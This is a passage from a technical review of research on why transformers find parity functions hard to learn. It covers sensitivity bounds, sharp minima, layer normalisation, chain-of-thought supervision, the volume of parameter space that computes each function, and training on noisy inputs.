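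Barak and colleagues found that training makes steady progress before the sudden improvement, though the loss does not show it. Random search does not explain the improvement, because it would sometimes succeed almost immediately, and none of a million training runs did. In a feedforward network, the gradient for the first-layer weight on bit i depends on the average of y·xᵢ times a factor that depends on the network's current response to the string, where y is the label. If bit i is relevant, y·xᵢ is the parity of the other k − 1 relevant bits, because xᵢ·xᵢ = 1. If it is irrelevant, y·xᵢ is a parity of k + 1 bits. Typical starting weights make the response correlate more strongly with the parity of k − 1 bits, so the gradient is slightly larger for relevant bits.

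Repeated steps amplify this difference, but the error barely falls until the relevant weights dominate. For a simplified network trained in infinitely small steps, Barak and colleagues proved that the error stays at or above 49% for almost all of the time before the network reaches the solution. The signal comes from a parity of k − 1 bits, which fits a conjecture reported in *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) that fully connected networks of limited width and depth need on the order of n^(k−1) gradient steps to learn a k-bit parity when every step uses new examples.

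### Attention compared with feedforward networks

A feedforward network usually has separate weights for every position, while an attention head can store a relevant position in a couple of numbers. In *Attention Learning is Needed to Efficiently Learn Parity Function*, Han and Ghoshdastidar (2025) used this difference to compare the two architectures' parameter counts.

If the relevant positions are known in advance, a feedforward network with one hidden layer can compute their parity with k neurons and only 2k + 2 distinct parameters. Learning the positions takes more parameters, because gradient descent cannot add missing connections. A network with no connection to position i gives the same output when bit i flips, so it fails whenever that bit is relevant. The network must therefore start with at least one weight for each of the n positions. The best guarantee that Han and Ghoshdastidar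 cite for such networks requires far more parameters, on the order of n·k⁷·log k.

Their transformer has k heads and places the n positions at equal angles around a circle. Each head has a direction, and training turns it towards one of the relevant positions. The network has 18k + 2 parameters, of which only 2k change during training. For 4 relevant bits out of 1,000, it has 74 parameters and trains 8 of them, while a feedforward network needs at least 1,000 parameters. The transformer needs fewer partly because it relies on precise values, since a head's direction must be exact enough to single out one of n angles.

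| Network | Parameters to compute a known k-bit parity | Parameters to learn an unknown one |
|---|---|---|
| Feedforward, one hidden layer | 2k + 2 | at least proportional to n |
| Transformer with k trained heads | 18k + 2 | proportional to k |

The comparison favours the transformer because its feedforward part computes the parity of k bits from the start and Han and Ghoshdastidar keep that part fixed, so training only has to find the positions of those bits. The proof also computes each gradient exactly, over all 2ⁿ strings, and needs a softmax so sharp that each head attends almost entirely to one position. Its guaranteed rate of progress contains a factor of 1/2^(n+1), so its bound on the number of steps can double with each extra input bit. The result is about the number of parameters, and it does not contradict the evidence that learning sparse parity takes many steps.

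Han and Ghoshdastidar also proved that the attention weights have to be trained. Suppose that a transformer has h heads with frozen attention and that only the feedforward network learns. When h is small compared with n, some position ranks low in every head's attention. In nearly all strings, many other positions outrank it, so it gets at most about 5h/n of any head's attention. Flipping the bit at that position hardly changes the feedforward network's input, but it reverses any parity that includes the bit. For some choice of relevant positions, the network therefore does no better than guessing unless h² times the size of the feedforward weights grows in proportion to n.

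This limit on growth can be mild in practice. With 4 frozen heads and 10,000 positions, the theorem stops ruling out success once the measure of weight size reaches 125. It does not show that a network with weights that large would succeed.

Attention also reduces the number of examples needed for learning. Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues found that feedforward networks need a number of examples proportional to the input length, even on the simplified version of their task. In the full version, where the relevant positions change with the prompt, a one-layer transformer needs at least one head for each relevant position, whereas one head is enough in Edelman and colleagues' construction because the relevant positions are the same in every string.

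### Learning a parity in steps

The search becomes much easier when training includes intermediate results. The parity of k bits can be computed in steps that each depend on only two inputs. The first step combines the first two relevant bits, and each later step combines the previous result with the next relevant bit. *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* proves that a one-layer transformer can learn a k-bit parity in a single gradient update if the loss includes the intermediate parities and the network receives the correct earlier results during training. Without intermediate supervision, any gradient-based method with finite precision needs many updates.

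According to the proofs in *Transformers with RL or SFT Provably Learn Sparse Boolean Functions, But Differently* (2025), attention finds the positions of the relevant bits one step at a time in supervised training on written-out steps, but all together in reinforcement learning, which adjusts the network according to rewards.

*Learn Your Own Thoughts* (2026) describes a method in which a network learns the parity of the first few bits, then adds one bit at a time, without being given written-out intermediate steps. After each phase, the method adds one of the network's own internal vectors to the input as a new token. This token carries the parity of the earlier bits, so in the next phase the network only has to combine it with one more bit. A theoretical analysis indicates that attention concentrates on the newest token because it is the easiest useful signal, which the paper calls "Attention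 Simplicity Bias". In experiments on parities of a subset of the bits, the method did much better than the same gradual curriculum without the added tokens.

Even functions with very low sensitivity can be hard to learn without supervision on intermediate results. *Minimalist Softmax Attention Provably Learns Constrained Boolean Functions* (2025) studies the AND or OR of k out of n input bits, where k is a fixed fraction of n. The average sensitivity of these functions is close to 0 when n is large. A single attention head finds the relevant bits in one gradient step if it receives intermediate supervision, but no polynomial-time method can train the same model without it, even with exponentially many examples.

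## Why transformers that compute parity are hard to find by training

An early explanation for why transformers struggle with parity was that no setting of their parameters computes it. Hahn (2019), in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*, proved this for transformers with hard attention, in which each head attends only to the position with the highest score. The proof fixes a small share of the input bits so that the first-layer heads attend to them whatever the other bits are. Each first-layer output then depends on only a few inputs. After repeating this for every layer, the final output depends on at most c of the unfixed bits, where c does not grow with the length of the string. On long strings, some unfixed bit therefore has no effect on the output. Flipping that bit changes the parity, so the transformer must get one of the two strings wrong. The argument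 fails for AND because a single 0 settles the answer, so one head can compute AND by attending to a 0 if there is one.

Practical transformers use soft attention, in which the softmax gives every position some weight. For these, Hahn proved a weaker result: flipping one bit can change the output at other positions by at most an amount proportional to 1/n. If every attention score lies between −A and A, no position gets more than about e^(2A)/n of the attention, which is 0.7% when A = 1 and n = 1,000. Adding layers multiplies the effect of a flip by a constant independent of n. As strings get longer, the outputs for two strings that differ in one bit, and therefore have opposite parity, become almost equal.

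The soft-attention result limits a transformer's confidence but not its accuracy, since a transformer that gives the right answer a probability of 0.5001 is still correct. Hahn noted that proving equally strong limits on accuracy would settle a major open problem in complexity theory.

### A two-layer transformer for parity

Chiang and Cholak (2022), in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, showed that perfect accuracy is possible by choosing the weights of a two-layer transformer by hand. Let k be the number of ones in the string, and n the number of tokens, including the extra token that carries the answer. The computation has three steps:

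1. A first-layer head attends equally to all positions, which gives the fraction k/n. It also computes 1/n.
2. At each position i, the feedforward network compares k/n with i/n, which is part of the position vector. It outputs 1/n at position k and 0 everywhere else.
3. In the second layer, one head favours odd positions and another favours even ones. The difference between their outputs is positive if k is odd and negative if k is even.

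The transformer made no errors on random strings of up to 1,000 bits, but its confidence fell as the strings got longer, as Hahn's result requires. For strings of even length n, the final value has size 2·tanh(c)/n², where c sets how strongly the heads favour their positions. With c = 1 and n = 100, the right answer gets a probability of 0.50004. Chiang and Cholak measured this with cross-entropy, an error measure that also penalises low confidence. The cross-entropy rose towards 1 bit per string, the score for guessing.

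Layer normalisation can restore the model's confidence. If ε, the small constant in its formula, is 0, a vector with the entries 0.0001 and −0.0001 becomes 1 and −1. Layer normalisation with ε = 0 breaks the assumption in Hahn's proof that no component magnifies differences by more than a fixed factor. Chiang and Cholak proved that the cross-entropy can then be made arbitrarily low at every length. In practice, software sets ε above 0. With ε = 0.00001, the same entries become only about 0.03 and −0.03, and confidence fades again on long strings.

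Chiang and Cholak then trained transformers with the same number of layers and heads and the same position vectors, but the networks did not learn parity under these settings or any of the many others they tried. To find out why, they started from the hand-built solution and varied the single weight that determines k/n. Around its correct value of 1, the error oscillated so rapidly that gradient descent could hardly recover the solution after even a small change. The error oscillates because changing the weight changes the effective count of ones. If the weight is 1.02, the network treats 50 ones as 51 and gives the wrong answer. With 500 ones, a weight of 1.002 is enough to cause the same mistake.

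The problem extends beyond this weight. As the fraction of ones rises from 0 to 1, parity switches n times, so a feedforward network that computes parity from that fraction must approximate a rapidly oscillating function. Lintilhac and Shaikh based their generalisation bound partly on this observation, expecting functions of higher degree to need larger weights and sharper minima.

By contrast, transformers easily learned the first-bit function, even though Hahn's bound applies to it too, since flipping the first bit changes the answer. They did worse on length generalization, the ability to handle inputs longer than any seen in training. After training on 10-bit strings, they scored barely above chance on 1,000-bit strings, because the attention on the first position became too diluted. Multiplying the attention scores by log n solved this for every training length. The 1/n bound therefore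 describes a real weakness, but it cannot explain why parity is so much harder to learn than the first bit.

### How many layers parity needs

The hand-built transformer uses position vectors that contain i/n, so they change with the length of the string. *A completely uniform transformer for parity* (2025) removed this dependence with a three-layer design. That design requires every position to attend to all the others, but most language models use causal masking, which lets each position attend only to itself and earlier ones.

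The four-layer transformer of Kozachinskiy and colleagues works with or without causal masking. It also converts the number of ones into a position and checks whether that position is odd or even. The first layer splits the string into a fixed number of interleaved strings, each with few ones for its length. The next three layers compute the parities of these strings in parallel, and the last feedforward network combines them. The transformer does not need layer normalisation because its position vectors grow as a power of the position. Attention scores therefore have no fixed limit A, so the 1/n bound does not apply. The score of the correct position exceeds every other score by an amount that grows at least as fast as n⁶, so this position gets nearly all the attention.

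The same paper's proof that one layer is not enough uses average sensitivity. In a one-layer transformer, each entry of a head's output is one sum divided by another, and each bit contributes one of two fixed amounts to each sum. The rest of the transformer's calculation is the same at every length, so the answer depends only on the signs of a fixed number of polynomials in the bits, whose degree does not grow with n. A theorem by Daniel Kane limits the average sensitivity of the sign of such a polynomial to roughly √n, which is too low for parity.

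Hahn and Rofin illustrate the gap between computing parity and learning it by writing parity as two nested majority votes. Suppose we mark each 1 in the input if more than half of the 1s lie at or before it. The number of 1s is odd exactly when more than half of them are marked. With two 1s, only the second is marked, which is exactly half. With three, the second and third are marked, which is more than half. Transformers easily learn majority and position comparisons separately but struggle to learn the combination. Each vote has an average sensitivity of around √n, and nesting the two raises it to n.

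### How layer normalisation amplifies one bit

Hahn and Rofin attribute the difficulty to the shape of the loss landscape, the error as a function of the network's parameters. They first calculate how much layer normalisation must amplify differences for a transformer to compute a sensitive function.

Layer normalisation subtracts the mean from the vector at each position, then multiplies the result by N = 1/√(variance + ε), which is large when the vector's entries are almost equal. For an input x, Hahn and Rofin define Blowup(x) as the product, across layers, of the largest value of 1 + N at any position in each layer. Blowup(x) limits how much the successive normalisations can magnify a difference as it passes from input to output. N cannot exceed about 316 when ε = 0.00001, and it has no upper limit when ε = 0.

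They proved that a transformer that computes f on strings of length n must satisfy

C · E[Blowup(x)²] ≥ as(f)/√(n log n) − H/n.

Here E is the average over all strings of length n, as(f) is the average sensitivity, and H is the number of attention heads per layer. C measures the magnitude of the weights and of the token and position vectors. It grows exponentially with the magnitude of the attention matrices above the first layer.

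A sensitive function therefore needs large weights, a large blowup or both. For parity, the right-hand side grows as √(n/log n), so the weights or the blowup must grow as the strings get longer. For majority and the first bit, it shrinks towards 0, so the bound doesn't require either to be large. A version of the theorem for individual strings requires a blowup of about n^(1/4), ignoring logarithmic factors, on or next to the few strings where majority is highly sensitive, but these strings are too rare to raise the average much.

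This result avoids the false alarm about the first bit because it covers almost all strings instead of every string. In a typical random string, ones and zeros are so well mixed that single flips barely redirect first-layer attention. The changes in a head's attention weights, summed over all n possible flips, grow only as log n, however large the first-layer scores are. The all-zeros string can be an exception, because if a head attends strongly to any 1, each flip redirects nearly all of its attention. Leaving out such rare strings removes the first-layer attention matrices from C, so the scores there can grow as log n without increasing C, which is what the first-bit function needs. This does not help with parity, because its requirement remains even when first-layer scores are unlimited.

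### Sensitive functions have sharp minima

The main theorem turns this trade-off into a statement about sharpness. Let θ be the list of all the transformer's parameters except its position vectors, and let T_θ(x) be its output on the string x, with the labels written as +1 and −1. Hahn and Rofin define sharpness as

S(ρ, n) = average of (T_θ₊Δ(x) − T_θ(x))²,

where the average is over random strings x of length n and random changes Δ to the parameters. Each change has total size ρ but a random direction. For a transformer with L layers whose vectors have d entries, where d is more than 12L, the theorem states that

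lim(ρ→0) liminf(n→∞) S(ρ, n) ≥ liminf(n→∞) as(T_θ)/n − L·e^(−Ω(d)).

The liminf is the lowest value that a quantity keeps approaching as n grows, and equals the ordinary limit when there is one. Ω(d) grows at least in proportion to d, so the last term is tiny for wide networks. The first term on the right is the normalised sensitivity. This term is halved if the outputs can take any value between −1 and +1.

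The order of the limits matters. One first fixes a change to the parameters, however small, and then lengthens the strings. On long enough strings, the average squared change in the output is at least roughly the normalised sensitivity.

Parity has a normalised sensitivity of 1 at every length, so a wide network that computes it must have a sharpness close to 1 or higher. A sharpness of 1 equals the squared error of a network that outputs 0, midway between the two labels, on every string. The normalised sensitivities of majority, the first bit and parity over a fixed number of bits tend to 0 as length grows, so the theorem sets no minimum sharpness for them. Parity over half of the bits has a normalised sensitivity of 0.5, so a network that computes it must be sharp.

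The proof relies on large blowups being rare. Layer normalisation amplifies strongly only when a vector's entries are nearly equal, and a small random change to the constants added just before it usually makes them less equal. In a network of width d, the chance that a vector stays within a small distance r of having equal entries shrinks roughly as r^(d−1), which is minute when d is large. After the change, the average sensitivity of a network with L layers is typically at most about n^(1/2 + 6L/d), which grows more slowly than n when d is above 12L. Large language models easily meet this condition. LLaMA 7B, for example, has 32 layers, so its width must exceed 384, and it is 4,096.

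The last step shows that the changed network computes a different function. The original function had much of its Fourier weight on high-degree terms and the new one has very little there, so the two must disagree on many strings.

Within the theorem's assumptions, every transformer that computes parity on long strings is therefore brittle in the same way as Chiang and Cholak's construction. The theorem also explains why transformers trained on parity generalize poorly to longer strings. Even if some parameter setting works at all lengths, a network whose parameters differ slightly from it will fail once the strings are long enough.

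The theorem also explains two of Bhattamishra and colleagues' findings. Random transformers have low sensitivity because settings that give high sensitivity occupy little of the parameter space. Kövér and colleagues later made this result exact for certain functions. Trained transformers should also prefer less sensitive functions if gradient descent tends to find flat minima, as some theoretical work suggests. On average over random training sets, a flat minimum of the training error limits the sensitivity of the whole function, even if no two training strings differ by a single flip.

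### Sharpness in trained networks

Hahn and Rofin tested the theory on parity, majority, the first bit and the mean of the bits, using transformers with two layers, two heads per layer and a width of 128. For each function and each string length from 4 to 30, they trained 10 networks. They measured sharpness by adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to the parameters. They discarded runs that had not learned the function, so the results cover only successful networks and don't measure how often training succeeds.

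| Function | Normalised sensitivity | Minimum sharpness on long strings | Measured rise in sharpness per extra bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | 1 | close to 1 | 0.050 |
| Majority | about 0.8/√n | none | 0.0018 |
| First bit | 1/n | none | 0.00006 |
| Mean | 1/n² | none | −0.00002 (not significant) |

Parity's sharpness rose about 28 times as fast as majority's and was already near 1 at 30 bits. Majority's smaller rise was also statistically significant. On much longer strings, majority's sharpness still increased, while sharpness for the first bit and the mean showed little trend. Hahn and Rofin left parity out of this comparison because training a similar network on such long strings was not feasible.

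They also varied the learning rate and the weight decay, a penalty that shrinks the weights during training. For every function, networks with smaller weights had a larger blowup, as the trade-off requires. At 5 bits, parity needed about the same combination of weight size and blowup as the other functions. At 10 to 20 bits, it needed a larger combination, which grew with length, while the other functions showed no clear dependence on length.

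Hahn and Rofin followed 39 successful runs on 25-bit parity. Sharpness jumped when the loss dropped towards zero, along with a small but abrupt rise in blowup. Weight decay then reduced the weights while blowup grew exponentially, so the networks' sensitivity came to depend less on large weights and more on blowup. Sharpness fell somewhat with further training but levelled off well above zero. Even after 100,000 steps, it was much higher than the level that the less sensitive functions reached quickly. This is better evidence than the initial jump. Some rise as the loss drops would be unsurprising for any function, because noise can disrupt little in a network that gives nearly the same answer to every string.

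Another experiment tested whether transformers prefer less sensitive functions when several functions fit the training data. Hahn and Rofin generated random functions on 10-bit strings and trained transformers on 128, 256 or 512 of the 1,024 possible strings. Across all 1,024 strings, the function each trained transformer computed was less sensitive on average than the original. Its sensitivity was lower when there were fewer training strings.

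The first network never learned the original function in full, so it cannot be used to compare that function fairly with the version the network extrapolated. Hahn and Rofin therefore trained new transformers on all 1,024 strings for each function. The networks that learned the less sensitive version had flatter minima, even when sharpness was measured only on the strings in the first network's training set. The results were averaged over 10 random functions, with 10 training sets of each size per function and 5 new networks per extrapolated function. They support the predicted link between low sensitivity and flatness, but they do not prove that the first network learned its function because of the flatness, since a separate bias toward low sensitivity would give the same result.

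### From sharp minima to failed training

The theorem describes the solutions but doesn't explain how training reaches them. Training can sometimes reach sharp minima, as the successful runs on 25-bit parity show. Bhattamishra and colleagues' transformers also learned parity on 20-bit strings but failed on 40-bit ones, and the theorem does not give the length at which training should start to fail. Hahn and Rofin acknowledge that a result about training itself may need further mathematical advances.

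Both results also concern very long strings, and the constants in the proof are large. C is at least 3,750 for any transformer, and the blowup is never below 1, so any transformer that computes parity automatically satisfies the trade-off formula until strings reach roughly 270 million bits. The proof guarantees nothing at 30 bits or fewer, but the experiments show the predicted pattern there, which is evidence that the same mechanism matters at practical lengths.

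The proofs cover only encoders. Most large language models are decoders, which use causal masking, and Hahn and Rofin leave open whether decoders have different limits. The theory also covers only functions with a single output value. Altabaa and colleagues, who later tested it against rival theories, add that it applies only to Boolean functions with uniformly random inputs.

The four-layer construction for parity falls outside the theorem for a different reason. Hahn and Rofin's argument needs layer normalisation and a bounded C, but the construction has no layer normalisation and its position vectors grow without limit. The theorem therefore neither conflicts with the construction nor shows that it is a sharp solution.

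Hahn and Rofin point out that sharpness is not straightforwardly related to performance on real data, and that a preference for low sensitivity helps only if the real task has low sensitivity.

### Why writing out intermediate parities helps

A chain of thought is a series of intermediate tokens that a model writes before its answer. Older work calls it a scratchpad. For parity, each token can be the parity of the bits so far. If xᵢ is the i-th bit and tᵢ is the i-th token of the chain, the rule is

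tᵢ = (xᵢ + tᵢ₋₁) mod 2, with t₀ = 0.

For the string 10110, the chain is 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, and the last token is the answer:

| Step | New bit | Previous parity | Token written |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

At step 4, the correct output depends only on the fourth bit and the third token. Flipping the first bit would change the parity of the whole string, but not the output of this step if the third token stays the same. Every step after the first therefore has a sensitivity of 2, regardless of the string's length. At the last step for a 300-bit string, only 2 of the 599 available tokens matter.

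Hahn and Rofin proved the same for any finite automaton, a machine that reads one symbol at a time and moves between a fixed number of states. The next state depends only on the current state and the next symbol, so the sensitivity of each step does not grow with the length of the input. The theorem therefore no longer implies that the solution must be sharp.

They tested this with an encoder-decoder transformer, which processes the input with one stack of layers and writes the output with another. Sharpness stayed low even at about 300 bits and showed no clear increase with length. The network was smaller than those in the earlier experiments, so the sharpness values are not directly comparable. Still, the trend is very different from the one for parity without a chain of thought, where sharpness rose steadily between 4 and 30 bits.

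The drawback is that the chain is as long as the input. Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers*, proved that to compute parity, hard-attention transformers need a chain that grows at least in proportion to the input. They extended Hahn's method, which fixes some input bits so that the attention heads attend to those bits. Fixing a few more bits for each token in the chain makes the entire chain constant. If the chain is much shorter than the input, many bits are still free, but changing them can no longer change the answer. The transformer therefore can't be computing parity, because flipping any one bit changes the parity. Soft attention has no such limit, since Kozachinskiy and colleagues' transformer computes parity without a chain, but a chain still helps soft-attention transformers because it lets training find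 a solution.

Amiri and colleagues also trained transformers on strings of 1 to 500 bits using shortened chains that included only every m-th parity. Training worked when m was at most about 3. Each token in the chain depends on m new bits and the previous token, so its sensitivity is m + 1. The sharpness theorem does not distinguish m = 3 from m = 10, because in both cases the sensitivity stays constant as the strings get longer. The obstacle is more likely the same one that makes sparse parity slow to learn as the number of relevant bits grows. Chains of meaningless dots helped much less than chains of parities, even with far more dots than input bits, so the benefit comes mainly from the intermediate results, not the extra tokens.

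## The share of parameter space that sensitive functions occupy

Hahn and Rofin proved that a transformer that computes parity on long strings stops doing so after a slight change to its parameters. Such transformers could still be common if enough of them were scattered through the parameter space, where each point is one setting of the parameters. Kövér and colleagues, including Hahn, therefore studied what share of this space computes a given function. The share that computes parity at every length is zero. Their theorem also gives zero for the first-bit function, which transformers learn easily, so a share of zero does not imply that training will fail.

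### From an average to a profile

The proof relies mainly on one entry in a function's sensitivity profile: the number of n-bit strings with sensitivity 0, written K₀(n). These are the strings whose answer survives any single flip. Average sensitivity does not determine this number, as the profiles for 100-bit strings show:

| Function | Average sensitivity | Strings with sensitivity 0 | Sensitivity of the other strings |
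|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | 100 | none | 100 |
| Parity of 4 bits | 4 | none | 4 |
| First bit | 1 | none | 1 |
| AND of 3 bits | 0.75 | half | 1 or 3 |
| Majority | about 8 | about 84% | 50 or 51 |

Kövér and colleagues also require a transformer's output to be at least ξ when the correct answer is 1 and at most −ξ when it is 0, where ξ is a fixed positive number called the margin. An output between these values counts as no answer. To compute a function at every length, a single parameter setting must meet this requirement on every string. This requirement excludes solutions whose outputs shrink toward zero as strings get longer, such as Chiang and Cholak's parity transformer without layer normalisation.

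### When the normalisation constant is positive

When ε, the small constant in layer normalisation, is above zero, Hahn's 1/n bound applies. Flipping one bit of a string of length n then changes the output by at most C/n, where C does not depend on the string or n. Two strings with opposite answers must have outputs at least 2ξ apart, so no single flip can reverse an answer once n exceeds C/(2ξ).

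Kövér and colleagues conclude that, on long enough inputs, the transformer either gives every string the same answer or leaves some strings without one. For example, if the output is the fraction of ones minus one half and the margin is 0.1, the transformer accepts strings with at least 60% ones, rejects those with at most 40%, and gives no answer in between. Under this standard, with a positive ε, the transformer can therefore compute neither majority nor parity.

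They also limit how many functions a transformer can compute at any one input length. If two parameter settings compute different functions, their outputs differ by at least 2ξ on some string. Outputs change only gradually as the parameters change, so the two settings must be some minimum distance apart, and only finitely many such settings fit into a bounded space. The limit does not depend on n, whereas the number of Boolean functions on n bits is 2^(2ⁿ). Such a limit is not very surprising, since a network of any architecture that stores a million parameters at 32 bits each can compute at most 2^32,000,000 functions.

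### When the constant is zero

With ε = 0, layer normalisation can magnify a difference without limit, and some settings do compute parity with a fixed margin at every length. The main theorem shows how rare they are. Draw the parameters uniformly from a bounded region, for a transformer with width d and L layers. With probability 1, for all sufficiently large n, the transformer has at least

n^((d−1)/(2L) − 5)

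strings of sensitivity 0. It therefore fails, on long enough strings, to compute any function for which K₀(n) is below this number. Parity has no strings of sensitivity 0, so the settings that compute it at every length have a total volume of zero.

The proof has five steps:

1. As in Hahn and Rofin's proof, normalisation runs away only when the entries of a vector are almost equal. Adding random constants between −ρ and ρ to the entries gives a standard deviation below η with probability at most (√d·η/ρ)^(d−1), which is tiny when d is large.
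2. Set η = n^(−ζ/(2L)), with ζ slightly below 1. For one string and k of its neighbours, the probability that any vector in the network falls below η is at most about (k+1)·n^(1−(d−1)ζ/(2L)).
3. If none does, the L layers together magnify differences by at most about n^(ζ/2). The effect of a flip depends on this factor for both strings, so it is at most about n^ζ · (1/n) = n^(ζ−1). This shrinks towards zero and eventually drops below 2ξ, at which point the flip cannot reverse the answer.
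4. The argument so far covers random changes around a single parameter setting. Kövér and colleagues cover the whole parameter space with small cubes and apply the bound inside each one.
5. For the number of strings in the theorem, and all n neighbours of each, the probability of a failure at length n is about n^(−3). Added up over all lengths, these probabilities have a finite sum. By the Borel–Cantelli lemma, failures then occur at only finitely many lengths, with probability 1.

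A version of the theorem covers normally distributed parameters, but only when their standard deviation is very small. For a network with a million parameters, the proof uses a standard deviation of about 0.0002, whereas Xavier initialisation at width 256 uses 0.0625. Kövér and colleagues believe the result extends to Xavier initialisation.

They also check that the bias is real by comparing random transformers with random Boolean functions, most of which might have strings of sensitivity 0 anyway. In a function chosen uniformly at random, a given string has sensitivity 0 if all n neighbours share its output, which has probability 2^(−n). There are 2ⁿ strings, so the expected number with sensitivity 0 is exactly one, and the probability of at least one is about 1 − 1/e, or 0.63. For a random transformer, that probability is 1 on long enough strings. The contrast grows over many lengths, because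 if we choose a new random function at each of 20 lengths, the chance that all 20 have such a string is about 1 in 10,000.

### How long is long enough?

For a transformer with LLaMA 7B's width of 4,096 and 32 layers, the exponent is 4,095/64 − 5, or about 59. At a length of 100 bits, the formula gives about 10¹¹⁸ strings, but only about 10³⁰ exist. The bound exceeds the number of possible strings until the length reaches about 535 bits, so the theorem cannot apply to shorter strings. The minimum length may be much greater, because it depends on constants that the proof does not give.

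Past that point, the guarantee covers only a tiny share of the strings. At 1,000 bits, it would cover about 10¹⁷⁷ strings of sensitivity 0 out of 10³⁰¹. Random transformers have far more sensitivity-0 strings in practice. Kövér and colleagues drew 500 networks under each of four initialisation schemes and measured their sensitivity on 100-bit strings. Under every scheme, the great majority of strings had sensitivity 0 or close to it. They suspect that the number of sensitivity-0 strings grows exponentially with length, but they could not prove it. These networks used a small positive ε, so the experiment does not directly test the ε = 0 theorem.

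### The first bit and sparse parities

The theorem rules out the first-bit function and sparse parities, however few bits they depend on, because they have no strings of sensitivity 0. It does not rule out the AND of 3 bits, even though AND depends on more bits than the first-bit function.

Transformers can still learn the excluded functions, as Bhattamishra and colleagues showed for dictator functions and 4-bit parity. Every transformer that Kövér and colleagues trained on the first bit of 100-bit strings learned it perfectly. Altabaa and colleagues trained transformers on inputs of 8 to 32 bits, and at least one of them solved sparse parity at every tested length up to 256. But when they trained directly on strings of 64 bits or more, at most one run in 25 succeeded at each length.

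Kövér and colleagues reconcile these results with the theorem by pointing out that it describes only sufficiently long strings. The fixed margin and fixed weights matter just as much. In Chiang and Cholak's hand-built transformer for the first bit, without layer normalisation, the output on an n-bit string is

±½ · e^c / (e^c + n),

where c is the attention score of the first position and the sign gives the answer. With c = 10, the output is about ±0.48 at 1,000 bits and ±0.01 at a million. The answer is correct at every length, but with a margin of 0.1 this transformer stops counting as a solution at about 88,000 bits. What the theorem calls a failure can therefore be a loss of confidence and not a wrong answer.

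If the score is log n instead of a constant, the output stays at ±0.25 at every length, and any larger multiple of log n also works. The theorem does not cover this case because it assumes the scores have a fixed limit. Lintilhac and Shaikh's flat solutions for sparse functions also use scores that grow as log n. Hahn and Rofin showed that growing first-layer scores do not help with full parity.

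### The conjecture about majority

Majority has far more strings of sensitivity 0 than the theorem requires, and transformers learn it reliably. Kövér and colleagues therefore conjecture that the parameter settings that compute it at every length have positive volume, which would distinguish majority from parity.

However, their own proof contradicts the conjecture whenever d is greater than 2L + 1, as it is in almost any practical transformer. The bound on a flip's effect holds for any string chosen in advance, including, at each length n, a nearly balanced string whose majority changes with one flip. The share of settings for which this flip moves the output by 2ξ or more is at most a constant times n^(1−(d−1)ζ/(2L)), which tends to zero as n grows. A setting that computes majority at every length must belong to this share for every n, so such settings have zero total volume.

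A simpler example leads to the same conclusion. A transformer can compute majority by comparing the fraction of ones with one half. With a threshold of 0.501, it gives the wrong answer on a 501-bit string with 251 ones. Any error in the threshold causes a mistake at some input length, and random parameters almost never give exactly one half.

The argument applies to every function that is not constant on long strings, so zero volume at all lengths cannot explain why transformers learn majority and the first bit but not parity. The difference could come from how quickly each function's region shrinks as strings get longer, but the proof gives the same upper limit for all three.

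### From volume to training

Gradient descent can easily approach a solution set even if the set has zero volume. For example, if a network with a single weight w must learn y = 2x, only w = 2 is exactly right. A random draw has zero probability of hitting that value, but gradient descent can get as close to it as we like. For strings of limited length, being close is enough. At any fixed length, if a parameter setting computes a function with some margin, slightly different settings usually compute it too, so the solutions have positive volume.

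Kövér and colleagues offer two arguments for extending their result to trained networks. The first is a Bayesian argument that if a set of parameter settings has zero probability to begin with, discarding the settings that do not fit the training data cannot give it positive probability. This is correct, but the training data contain only strings of limited length, and many settings that fail on much longer strings can still fit the data.

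A second argument relies on *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* (Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues, 2024), which links the volume of parameter settings that compute the target function to how well a random network that fits the data generalises. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) explains the logic in terms of guessing. If a random setting computes the target with probability p, finding one takes about 1/p guesses, and the number of examples needed for good generalisation grows as log(1/p). This guarantee weakens as p shrinks and disappears when p = 0. Learning may still succeed without the guarantee, and gradient descent does not guess at random.

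Volume may also predict the outcome of training better when there is more data. Pakman and colleagues studied small convolutional networks whose weights are all +1 or −1. Among the weight settings that fit all the training images, they estimated how many reach each level of test accuracy, then compared the most common level with the accuracy that gradient training reached. Gradient training's advantage generally shrank as the training set grew from 30 to 600 images. They did not test transformers.

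### Profiles of trained transformers

Kövér and colleagues trained transformers on 10,000 strings of 100 bits for each function. The networks that learned the first bit had sensitivities clustered at 1, and those that learned majority had clusters at 0 and around 50, matching the correct profiles. Networks trained on parity became more sensitive on some strings but never reached the correct profile. Sparse majorities and sparse parities, over 5 to 50 bits, showed patterns similar to the full versions.

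Networks trained on random labels for 40-bit strings were also biased towards low sensitivity. Some of this bias may reflect failed training, because networks with certain randomly chosen sizes and learning rates could not fit the labels at all and had sensitivities close to 0.

Kövér and colleagues write in their conference summary that their framework predicts which functions are learnable and that the experiments confirm this. The first-bit results do not fit that claim, because the theorem groups the first bit with parity but in training it behaves like majority. The difficulty of finding the relevant bits explains the results on sparse functions better than the framework does. Even the smallest sparse parity in these experiments has 5 relevant bits out of 100, and Bhattamishra and colleagues could not get good results at that size either.

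## When training inputs are noisy and the simpler function is wrong

Bhattamishra and colleagues found that transformers can learn a sparse function even when many of the training labels are wrong. Peters and colleagues kept the labels correct and corrupted the inputs instead. They drew a random string x, computed its label f(x), and then flipped each bit of x with probability p to get a noisy string z. They trained the network to predict f(x) from z alone, then tested it on clean strings to see whether it had learned f.

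This can fail even if training goes perfectly. The function that best predicts labels from noisy strings often differs from f and is usually less sensitive.

### Why the best guess can be simpler than the truth

Suppose f is the AND of 3 bits and each bit flips with probability 0.25. If the noisy string is 111, the probability that the original was also 111 is 0.75³, or about 42%, so the label is more likely to be 0. For any other noisy string, a label of 1 is even less likely. The best predictor on noisy strings therefore always answers 0, with an error of 12.5%, while applying AND to the noisy string gives an error of about 14.5%. On clean strings, AND is always right, but the constant answer is still wrong 12.5% of the time. The noise has reduced the average sensitivity of the best predictor from 0.75 to 0.

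In general, the best predictor answers 1 on a noisy string z when

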